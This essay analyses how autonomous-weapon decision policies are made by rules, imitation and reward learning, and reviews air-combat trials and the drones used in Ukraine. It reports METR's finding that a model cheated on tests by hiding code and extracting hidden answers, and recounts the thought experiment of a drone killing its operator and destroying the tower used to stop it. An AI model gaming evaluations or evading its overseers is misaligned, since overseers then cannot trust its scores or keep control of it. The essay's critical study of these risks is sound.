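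Recordings of an air defence crew would be even more lopsided. Suppose the operators make one choice per second through an eight-hour shift and fire in 20 of those seconds. A policy that never fires would agree with them on 99.93% of the shift's 28,800 examples. Engineers could give the 20 shots more weight and penalize some mistakes more than others, as Skydio did. But they can't directly inspect a human operator's priorities, so someone would have to write down how much worse it is to hit a helicopter than to miss a drone. Avoiding that kind of work was the reason for choosing imitation.

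### Cues that accompanied the decision

Causal confusion occurs when software that copies human decisions relies on a cue that accompanied a decision but did not justify it. The main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of people driving, the light predicts braking well, so the software learns to rely on it. When the software drives, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car does not brake for a pedestrian. Software trained with the dashboard covered drives better, even though it has less information.

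The cue need not be a result of the decision. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations how to fetch a cup. The cup always stands next to a bowl in the demonstrations, so the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. This works until someone moves the bowl.

Experiments by de Haan and colleagues show how easily a test can miss the fault. They trained pairs of policies on simple control tasks and video games, and gave one policy in each pair an extra input that revealed the expert's previous action. Both policies predicted the expert almost perfectly on new recordings. When they had to act, the policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving study in which software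 that knew the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for software without that information, though both figures varied widely. An acceptance test that measures agreement with past operators would therefore choose the software that averaged more collisions.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a common failure in imitation learning, in which the learner repeats its last action. People usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so repetition predicts their behavior well. A weapon with this flaw could keep firing after the target has turned away.

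Suppose operators in an earlier campaign attacked vehicles driving in convoy at night because informants had identified the passengers. The recordings show the convoys and the darkness, but not the informants' reports. Software trained on the recordings could match all of these decisions by attacking night convoys, and would then attack a wedding party driving home in convoy at night. Better cameras would not prevent this, because the operators relied on information that a camera could not record.

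Engineers can sometimes find out which cues mattered. De Haan and colleagues suggest changing one cue, keeping everything else the same, and asking the expert again. If a driver gives the same answer with the brake light on and off, the light was not her reason for braking. With $n$ cues there are $2^n$ possible sets of reasons, but they needed far fewer questions than DAgger because they asked only about situations where the candidate explanations led to different actions. *GABRIL* (2025) instead steers the learner towards what people attended to, using records of where they looked. Either method could catch the brake light error, but not recover the informants' reports, because the recording contains no trace of them.

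### Copying mistakes and unlawful acts

The error rate $\varepsilon$ measures how often the copy departs from the operators' decisions, but the legal question is how often it departs from what the law requires. If operators are wrong in 5% of cases and the copy departs from them in 0.1%, the copy is wrong in between 4.9% and 5.1% of similar cases. Closer imitation would only bring this figure nearer to 5%, because lawful and unlawful shots are both labelled "fired".

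In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much data a learner needs to filter out an expert's occasional errors and match an error-free expert. If the learner has only recordings, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, unless errors are very rare. This is plausible because error-free recordings become rarer as tasks get longer. If an operator errs at random on 5% of steps, the chance that a recording of 100 steps contains no error is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If the learner can instead ask the same imperfect expert about the situations it reaches, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially.

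These results do not help much with prejudice. When the learner does not know the pattern of the errors, the guarantee in Sriraman and colleagues requires that errors are not too frequent and do not concentrate too heavily on one wrong action. Slips of the finger fit those conditions, but an operator who mistakes the men of one ethnic group for fighters makes the same error every time, so asking her again produces the same answer.

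Copying can even strengthen a prejudice. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, given at a UN side event, Ray Acheson, the director of Reaching Critical Will, said that military AI in general amplifies human bias as well as replicating it (Acheson, 2025). Behavioural cloning can do this when the policy always takes the more probable action. Suppose that, on the same evidence, operators fired at 60% of men in local dress and 40% of other men. The cloned policy would fire at every man in local dress and none of the others, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. Sampling actions from the learned probabilities would keep the gap at 20 points, but few commanders would accept a weapon that fires at random.

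Other biases are harder to notice. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that bias in military AI is often subtler than policy debates suggest, and that it may especially affect precautions in attack. For example, operators may have checked twice before firing in a wealthy district but only once in a poor one. A system trained to copy them would do the same, even though a reviewer might find no recording that looked like an unlawful attack.

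Because the recordings leave out the operators' reasons, "held fire" can also mean that the launcher had jammed or that someone had fallen asleep. The recorded actions also depend on the orders in force at the time. When orders change, the makers of a cloned policy have no written rule to edit and may need new recordings made under the new orders. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) recommends that weapons keep records that trace inputs to actions. For a cloned policy, such records could show investigators what the sensors reported before a shot, and perhaps which signals affected the decision most. They would not show whether the operators whose decisions the policy copied had good reasons for them.

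### Can people select better demonstrations?

Engineers can choose which of the operators' recorded decisions a weapon copies, just as armed forces choose instructors instead of having recruits imitate whoever is on duty. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021), which the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored, says that makers can best address copied bias when they collect the data, by using demonstrators from different backgrounds. Lawyers could also review the recordings, with more time than the operators had, and reject the bad decisions.

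Reviewing 10,000 shots at ten minutes each would take one lawyer about 1,670 hours, or less than a year. If 5% of the shots were unlawful, and she rejected 90% of those and none of the lawful ones, the unlawful share would fall to about 0.5%. A policy trained on the remaining shots might well behave better than the average operator.

The bad shots that the lawyer missed would mostly be ones that look lawful on the recording, though, because the decisive fact is missing from it or because she shares the operators' assumptions. Witnesses might not point them out, given how many soldiers and Marines said they would not report a comrade. Deleting a bad shot also leaves the software without an example of what to do in that situation. It would be better for the lawyer to change the label to "hold fire", and the software would then copy her decision instead of the operator's. She would also have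 to search the 28,780 seconds of each shift in which nobody fired for shots that the operators should have taken.

Choosing a wider range of demonstrators helps against one person's prejudice, but not against one that a whole army shares. It may also weaken the protection against compounding errors, because people from different backgrounds will probably disagree more often, and the favourable result of Foster and colleagues assumes an expert whose choices do not vary.

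Causal confusion is the more serious objection, because it can arise even if every recorded decision was lawful. In the convoy example, what the informants knew may have justified each attack. A lawyer who read their reports would approve all of the recordings, and the software could still learn to attack night convoys. Asking people which of the software's behaviours they prefer, and training it on their answers, does not reliably solve this. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learners developed causal confusion even when trained on many such comparisons.

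Selection therefore works best where the sensors record the reasons for a decision, as they might for an object that flies straight at a base across open water. Elsewhere, reviewers would have to add cases, such as a bus at night or the same convoy by day, that break up misleading combinations, and say what should happen in each. They would have to anticipate cases like the bus, and rule-writers had the same difficulty with the farmer's rifle.

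## What does a weapon learn when it is trained by reward?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning does not copy an operator's mistakes from recordings, and it can outperform any operator at whatever its reward function measures. But the people who write that function must include everything they care about.

The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at time step $t$. At the base beside the town, it might include the positions and speeds of nearby objects and the number of interceptors left. After each *action* $a_t$, the state changes and the software receives a *reward* $r_t$, which is a positive or negative number. The *discounted return* is the sum of all the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

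$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The aim of training is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes.

Even the discount factor $\gamma$ affects how much each outcome counts in training. With one step per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives after 20 seconds counts for 82% of its full value, and one that arrives after 100 seconds for 37%. If the wreckage of a drone takes 20 seconds to fall, a smashed roof counts for almost a fifth less than it would if the damage were immediate. Engineers often choose $\gamma$ to make training work well, and they may not notice that their choice also reduces the weight of delayed damage.

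Nobody tells the software the reward function. It has to try actions to find out which ones are rewarded, as Mace explains in *Episode 12* of a podcast by the US research organisation MITRE. It must balance exploration (trying new actions) against exploitation (repeating what has worked). Unlike the car that copied good drivers, a car that learns by reward will hit the kerb many times in training and learn to steer back.

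### Why training takes place in simulation

Learning by reward involves too many collisions to be practical with a real drone, so the training has to be simulated. Alex Tapley, a MITRE engineer whom Mace interviewed, said that a program can sometimes copy an expert's behaviour within 100 episodes, or runs through the task, while learning the same thing by reward could take 20,000 or 30,000. With a weapon, exploration also includes firing at the wrong things, so a policy that starts out knowing nothing would have to shoot at rescue helicopters, for example, before it learned not to.

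Simulation is also much faster. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) helped to run a contest between simulated fighter aircraft for the US military. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, they considered reinforcement learning well suited to the contest, partly because the simulator ran much faster than real time and partly because the game's fixed rules were easy to turn into rewards. Helsing (2025), a European defence company, claims that its air combat software gains "decades" of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours. If "decades" means 20 years, that is 7,300 times faster than real time.

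The simulator can also score every shot, because it created the object in the sky and has a record of whether it was an attacking drone or a journalist's. After a real engagement, investigators may need weeks to find out what the object was, and sometimes they never do.

The policy learns to do well in the simulator, even where the simulator is wrong. Suppose the programmers save computing time by removing wreckage from the simulation when it falls below 50 metres. No wreckage hits a house, so the policy learns that shooting above the town carries no penalty. Tapley worried that simulated objects do not look like real ones, and that a robot may fail to apply what it has learned when it moves outdoors. Engineers can reduce this problem by measuring how real sensors and aircraft behave and correcting the simulator. They will find it harder to check the simulated people, who behave as a programmer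 thought they would. Examples are a hobbyist whose drone drifts towards the base in the wind and a driver who speeds up because soldiers frighten him.

### The price of a wrongful engagement

Suppose the system at the base detects an object and has time only to fire or hold fire. A correct engagement earns $R$, a wrongful one costs $C$, and holding fire earns nothing. If $p$ is the probability that engaging would be right, the expected reward for firing is

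$$pR - (1-p)C .$$

This is greater than zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{C}{R+C} .$$

If $C = 9R$, the software fires when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If $C = 99R$, the threshold rises to 99%. The 90% threshold in the toy rules for the base therefore implies that one wrongful engagement cancels out nine correct ones. A system that shot down nine attacking drones and a rescue helicopter in one night would score zero, the same as if it had been switched off.

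Like a cloned policy, a network trained by reward may have no explicitly written threshold, even if it behaves as though it had one. Training also only approximates the best policy, so the actual threshold may be higher for some kinds of object than for others.

The threshold also depends on rewards that seem to have nothing to do with wrongful engagements. Suppose a commander complains that too many attackers get through, and the engineers add a penalty $M$ for each one that the system fails to engage. Holding fire now has an expected reward of $-pM$, and the condition for firing becomes

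$$p > \frac{C}{R+M+C} .$$

With $C = 9R$ and $M = 9R$, the threshold falls from 90% to about 47%. The penalty for hitting a helicopter is unchanged, but the system will now fire at some objects that are more likely to be innocent than hostile.

The software also learns $p$ in the simulator, which may contain the wrong mix of objects. Suppose an attacking drone is 20 times as likely as a civilian one to produce a certain radar reading. If the simulator contains equal numbers of both, an object with this reading is an attacker with probability $20/21$, or about 95%, and a policy trained with $C = 9R$ learns to fire. If there are ten civilian drones for every attacker near the real town, the probability falls to $20/30$, or about 67%, but the trained policy still fires. Engineers have good reason to fill the simulator with attackers, because the software learns little about stopping them when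 there are few. They can correct for the imbalance if they know the real proportions, but those change during a war.

### Why the law does not supply the number

The ratio of $C$ to $R$ sets how many correct engagements make up for a wrongful one, but IHL does not allow such a trade. Destroying nine military drones does not entitle an army to attack a civilian helicopter. Setting $C$ to infinity to reflect this prohibition would raise the threshold to 100%, and a weapon that is never completely certain would then never fire. Someone therefore has to choose a finite $C$ for the weapon to be of any use.

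Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets out much of IHL, addresses uncertainty by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It gives no percentage for either duty. What is feasible depends on the time and other sensors available, so a commander with ten minutes must do more checking than a commander with ten seconds. Engineers could vary $C$ with the circumstances, but they would then need a justified number for each set of them, much like the entries in the ethical governor's table.

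Proportionality would need further numbers, because $C$ covers only engagements of the wrong object. Someone would have to decide how much reward to subtract for each expected civilian death and how much to add for the military advantage. A large enough advantage would then offset any number of deaths in the reward, unless the designers also set a limit.

Commanders have the same problem. An officer who fires when she is fairly sure but not certain accepts some risk of a wrongful attack, and an observer could work out a ratio from her decisions. A written ratio at least lets a lawyer object to $C = 9R$ before training begins. But the officer can ask for more information in one case, act quickly in another, and explain the difference. If a lawyer objects after the software has been trained, the engineers have to change the reward and train it again.

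They could avoid this by using learning only to estimate $p$ and using a written threshold to make the decision. That seems better when the choice is simply whether to fire, although it gives up the main attraction of reinforcement learning, which is finding good sequences of actions. It also depends on accurate estimates of $p$.

Software can also infer the reward from human behaviour. Mace describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which software learns its own reward function by looking for principles that explain a set of demonstrations. If operators fired whenever they were at least 80% sure, the software might infer that $C = 4R$. Nobody has to choose the number, but it reflects the operators' mistakes and the gaps in the recordings, as a cloned policy does.

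### Rewards that miss the point

Even carefully chosen reward values don't help if the formula rewards the wrong thing. This problem is called reward misspecification, and Amanda Vu, another MITRE engineer, gave Mace an example. A researcher wanted a robot to hammer a nail into wood, so he based the reward on how far the nail went in. The robot learned to smash its limb into the nail. The team then added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail.

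Vu did not name the researcher or give any data, so this is an anecdote, but it shows why people cannot simply fix each fault as they find it. The first formula did not account for the robot's body. The second did not require the robot to keep hold of the hammer, because anyone who had used a hammer would take that for granted. The robot had no such experience, and both of its methods drove in the nail.

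Designers also create such loopholes when they try to make learning easier. A reward that comes only at the end of a long task gives the software little guidance, so they may add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping is prone to encouraging unintended behaviour. At the base, the engineers might give 1 point for stopping a drone and, to encourage tracking, 0.1 points for every second that the system tracks an approaching drone. Ten extra seconds of tracking would then earn as much as stopping the drone, so the policy would learn to wait until the last moment when it could still bring each drone down. DeMay's team preferred to start the software on easier versions of the task and gradually make them harder, which can make shaping unnecessary.

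Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that is rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire in a conflict zone and ends up attacking construction sites and firework displays. Their scenario combines a bad reward with a detector that cannot tell gunfire from other loud noises. A better detector would prevent these attacks, but the weapon would still be rewarded for destroying the microphones that measure the sound.

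Recent evidence suggests that more capable software still does this. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It defined cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

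The cheating made the results almost impossible to interpret. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

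GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model, not a weapon, and METR did not trace the cheating to a particular reward in its training. METR noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. The finding is still relevant to weapons because a high score in a simulator can come from skill or from a flaw in the scoring, and a tester cannot tell which from the score alone. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see. If later models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

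### The drone that did not kill its operator

The best-known example of a weapon exploiting its reward is a simulation that never took place. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described to a London conference a simulated drone whose task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), he said training had reinforced the destruction of missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator when the operator refused permission. After the trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

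The story spread widely on social media, and the Air Force then denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, but that nobody needed to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the thought experiment came from outside the military but does not name its source. Full Fact found no evidence that the event had taken place, though it could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners might have run.

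The scenario is plausible only under certain conditions. The simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy, and the drone would have to attack them often enough during exploration for training to reinforce those attacks. More importantly, the drone would have to be allowed to fire unless told not to. If it could fire only after receiving a "go", killing the operator would leave it with no way to earn points. The designers of a real weapon could therefore remove this particular incentive by requiring a positive signal for each attack, provided the software could not send the signal itself. But this solution is not available for a system like the one at the base, which fires without anyone approving each shot.

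### Learning to fight in the air

Air combat has produced the clearest public evidence of what reinforcement learning can do in a military setting. In 2019 and 2020 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held a contest in which eight teams, from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin, built software to fly simulated F-16s. DeMay and colleagues created the simulator and a range of opponents. The simplest opponents flew straight ahead, others followed short scripts, and the most advanced learned by self-play, in which a new version of the program fights older, frozen versions of itself. Whenever the new version won often enough, a copy of it joined the pool of opponents.

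Self-play suits dogfights because the opponent improves as the program does. It would help less with choosing targets, because bystanders such as airliners are not competing, and their simulated behaviour has to come from a programmer or from data. Self-play also covers only the tactics that the program discovers, and someone else could train an opponent specifically to beat that program.

In the final in August 2020, the program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a virtual reality headset and won 5–0. Five fights against one pilot are a small sample, and a program with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would still win all five about one time in 20. But the way it won suggests a bigger advantage. DeMay and colleagues report that it usually got its kill as the two aircraft first met, and that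 the pilot survived those early passes only in the last fight.

The contest favoured the software in several ways. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) points out that each fight was one against one, within visual range and with guns only. The programs also had "perfect state information", meaning exact data about both aircraft that they did not have to work out from sensors. The organisers could only partly reproduce this for the pilot. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which entered one of the losing teams, adds that fighter pilots do not normally train in virtual reality, and that Heron's program won by attacking head-on, a difficult manoeuvre that pilots do not typically use. Pilots may have good reasons to avoid it, such as the danger of a collision, which in a simulation means only losing the fight. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow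 Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the agency's programme manager, who praised the result but described the setting as a "limited environment".

The contest's design meant it could not show how a program chooses targets, because the only other aircraft was always the enemy. This made $p$ always 1, so the term $(1-p)C$ in the expected reward was zero and firing earned $R$ whatever the value of $C$. A program trained with a large penalty for wrongful shots would therefore have behaved exactly like one trained with no penalty.

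In December 2022, developers moved their software from simulation to a real aircraft, a specially modified F-16 called the X-62A, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the X-62A made 21 test flights by September 2023 and that during that year it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but never had to during the dogfights.

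These flights are good evidence that learned software can control a real fighter close to another aircraft. The Air Force's announcement gives no score, so the flights don't show that the software fights better than a pilot. The announcement also describes the software only as "machine learning". The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, which suggests that moving from simulation to the air took a lot of work, though some of the changes may have been unrelated to the learned policy. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a US test pilot, the flights lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air-to-air combat. Without real sensors, they could not test whether the software would recognise an enemy, let alone a lawful target.

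On 28 May and 3 June 2025, Helsing and the Swedish aircraft maker Saab let Centaur, Helsing's software trained by self-play, control a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea. The flights simulated combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fight opponents they cannot see. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire. In the third flight, according to Saab (2025), Centaur faced a real Gripen D and used sensor data to track it. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and at times cut off the data from command and control.

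Centaur therefore dealt with at least some of the uncertainty that the 2020 contest left out. Helsing claims it has "human-level" ability, but neither company's announcement gives results that outsiders could use to judge this. The opponent was also a friendly aircraft playing the enemy by agreement, so its identity was settled before take-off. Beyond visual range, deciding whether a distant object is an enemy fighter, an airliner or a returning ally can be the hardest part of the engagement. The pilot received a cue but still decided whether to fire, and in a real fight would have to judge quickly whether to trust the cue.

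DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI program was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot aboard who could take back control by flipping a switch. The agency plans to use these aircraft for multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of such software in war. To answer the legal questions, the tests would need to include aircraft that the software should leave alone and give it credit for doing so.

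## Which of these methods do real weapons use?

Air-combat trials are public demonstrations and a poor guide to the weapons that armies already use. Outsiders seldom learn how engineers made the decision policies in those weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of 26 military systems, based on public information up to 2024, that marks 14 as deployed. The table gives each system's developer, country, use and status, but not which parts engineers trained or how. Seven of the 26 are command systems, which help people plan or choose targets. The table also lists systems simply because they are unmanned, so inclusion does not show that software selects the targets.

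The Geran-2 is a Russian loitering munition. In *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, Murdoch (2026) reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that Geran drones can now navigate using stored pictures of the terrain, which makes them harder to stop by jamming satellite signals. This system guides the drone to a location but does not choose what to hit there.

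The evidence that Lancet, another Russian loitering munition, picks its own targets is weaker than its reputation suggests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as a drone that identifies targets independently, but in the same sentence they write that it "reportedly" has AI-based targeting. Its wide use in Ukraine does not show that it picks its own targets, because a remotely piloted drone could have made the same strikes. The public does not know how often Lancet's software rather than its operator picks the target, or how the makers produced that software. The table lists Kargu, a loitering munition from the Turkish company STM, as deployed, but the same information is missing for it. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

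### A strike in Zaporizhzhia

A small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times report on the strike. Ukrainian officers and experts who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software chose a target there. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to steer around a nearby building.

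News outlets called the drone "fully autonomous", for example in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). But Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, says that such technology does not amount to full autonomy at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. If the investigators are right, the drone would still meet the expert group's definition, because people chose only the place and the software chose the object.

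Nvidia, the US chip company, confirmed from photographs that the recovered computer was its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs several hundred dollars, but could not confirm what it was doing. Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, and a drone could use one for navigation alone. The absence of remote-control antennas is better evidence of autonomous targeting, since without a radio link no operator could have picked the target during the final approach. The best evidence is the module's unencrypted data, which researchers said contained pictures of the terrain and code listing the categories of object that the system had learned to recognise and attack.

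Ukrainian officials make similar claims about other Russian drones. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* names two models, the V2U and the MS001, that have the same module, and reports that Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U selects its own targets. These claims come from one side in the war, although Ukraine does have the wreckage.

### Target lock

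Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. The operator finds an object on the video feed and marks it. The software then follows the object from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course, so jamming after that no longer protects the target. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the TFL-1, a module from the company The Fourth Law that adds this function to different drones. Target lock alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the particular object.

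Small differences in wording can change that answer. Ukraine's defence ministry says the guidance system of a drone called LITAVR "identifies the target" and steers to it, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. In HuffPost's version, the system identifies the *selected* target. If HuffPost is right, a person chooses the target and LITAVR finds it again. The ministry's wording could also describe a drone that chooses its own target.

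Target lock does not necessarily involve learning. UNIAN reports that it can be pre-programmed or a more advanced system that uses AI. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that every system now on the battlefield keeps a person substantially involved. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who says the operator guides the drone to an area and the drone then searches for a target by itself. This is consistent with Zhluktenko's account only if choosing the area counts as substantial involvement.

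### A division of components

Weapons in service are commonly described as combining a learned perception component with an engagement sequence written by people. The files from Zaporizhzhia fit this description well, since a list of categories to attack is a written rule that uses the output of a trained recogniser. The design also makes engineering sense. A drone that destroys itself in its only attack would gain little from a policy that plans long sequences of actions, and a list is easier to produce than thousands of recorded decisions or a realistic simulator.

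For most weapons, though, nobody outside the manufacturer can check this account. No public description of Lancet, Kargu, the V2U or target lock mentions a firing decision learned from operators or from reward, but manufacturers have good reasons not to advertise one. The account is also wrong for some older weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking drone from the late 1980s, which relied on simple tracking functions and did not need a learned recogniser. It seems fair to treat the account only as the best guess about recent attack drones.

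Describing a whole weapon by one method simplifies, even when the description is right. The Zaporizhzhia drone had to find its way to the station, recognise objects, choose one and steer into it. Its makers could have used a different method for each task, and the failure was apparently in the steering. Calling the whole weapon "rule-based" because of its list, or "learned" because of its recogniser, would therefore do little to explain why three people died. Rules, imitation and reinforcement learning are ways of making components. Describing a weapon properly means stating how its makers produced each component and whether an error in that component alone can cause a wrongful strike.

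### Imitation first, reward second

Engineers can also combine two methods in the same component, first training a policy to copy human demonstrations and then improving it with reinforcement learning in a simulator. Copying gives the policy a reasonable starting point, which avoids much of the random trial and error. In the second stage, the policy learns from the consequences of its own mistakes, which the demonstrations seldom contain.

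To stop the software from abandoning what it copied, engineers can subtract a penalty for moving away from the copy. Let $\pi_0$ be the copied policy, $r(s,a)$ the expected reward for an action, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With the usual textbook penalty, the best policy for a single decision is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta} .$$

Suppose operators fired in 20% of situations of a certain kind, and the reward is 1 for firing and 0 for holding fire. With $\beta = 1$, the new policy fires 40% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$ about 65%. If firing and holding fire earn the same reward, the policy stays at 20%. So a habit such as checking twice in rich districts and once in poor ones persists through the second stage unless the designers make the reward depend on it.

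Under the same formula, the operators' restraint gives little protection. Suppose they almost never fired at some kind of object, and the copy gives firing a probability of 0.1%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same reward, the new policy fires about 96% of the time. Only a probability of exactly zero would stay low whatever the reward, and trained networks seldom produce one. If attacking a certain kind of object is always forbidden, the makers need a separate rule to prevent it.

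### Fixed limits around a learned policy

Such a rule can sit between the policy and the weapon's trigger. Let $g(s) = 1$ if every written limit allows an engagement and 0 otherwise. The weapon then does

$$a = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } g(s) = 1, \\ \text{hold fire} & \text{if } g(s) = 0. \end{cases}$$

Arkin's ethical governor works this way and includes the laws of war among its conditions. The usual limits are simpler and restrict the area, the time, the type of target and the number of engagements. As long as the policy cannot bypass or alter $g$, it can never fire when $g(s) = 0$, regardless of its training. Proving this does not require understanding the policy.

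The value of the proof depends on what the weapon has to measure. Limits on the number of engagements and on time require a counter and a clock, which are inside the weapon and usually reliable, although the Patriot battery at Dhahran had trouble with its clock. A limit on area requires the weapon to measure its position. Jamming can make a drone's navigation wrong by two kilometres, and the drone may then attack outside its area while its software registers that it is inside.

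A limit on target type is the weakest kind of limit, because it depends on the recogniser it is supposed to constrain. If the recogniser labels a school bus a military truck, a weapon limited to military trucks can still attack the bus.

Capping the number of engagements also limits the harm less than it seems to. Suppose a weapon is allowed four engagements, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrongful. If it uses all four, the chance that at least one is wrongful is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. If the errors have a common cause, such as four similar buses on the same road, all four engagements may be wrongful. An army that launches 100 of these weapons has authorised up to 400 engagements, each of which may kill more than one person.

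Limits can even change what a policy learns, if engineers include them in the training. Take the system at the base, which earns $R$ for a correct engagement and loses $C$ for a wrongful one. If it has a fixed number of shots, using one now means giving up whatever that shot might have earned later, which is worth $V$ on average. Firing then pays only if

$$p > \frac{C + V}{R + C} .$$

With $C = 9R$ and $V = 0.5R$, the system needs 95% confidence to fire. As the time limit approaches, an unused shot is less likely to be useful later, so $V$ falls towards zero and the threshold drops towards 90%. The system therefore fires more readily shortly before it switches off, even though the penalty for hitting a helicopter stays the same.

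Within the limits, the learned policy still controls which objects the weapon attacks, in what order, and whether it holds back when an ambulance arrives. The commander largely determines how much that matters by choosing where and for how long the weapon operates. The policy has far more chances to do harm in a day over a city than in ten minutes over empty sea.

US policy relies heavily on such choices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the defence department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but a person does not have to approve each engagement. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that a department memo from January had apparently removed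 this requirement. In late April, the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as in force. Its account of the directive is probably the better guide, because it reports to Congress and the department must notify Congress of any change within 30 days.

### General-purpose models

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a combined design. Developers first train it to predict a huge quantity of text, which is a form of imitation, and then usually adjust it with reinforcement learning. The text covers almost every subject, so hardly any of it records an operator deciding whether to shoot. In principle, such a model could serve as a weapon's perception component, for example by describing what a camera shows, or as its decision policy.

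A commander could give a language model written instructions, such as "never engage an ambulance". The model would receive them as more input, and training only makes it likely that the output will comply. This would look like a rule-based design, but in the toy policy for the base, the software executes the rules, so people can prove what it will do. An instruction in a prompt is therefore no substitute for a limit in separate code.

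The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that the US defence department was not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) inside autonomous weapons. The known military uses of these models are analysis and planning. For instance, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Scale AI's Defense Llama as a demonstrated system for command, targeting and writing reports.

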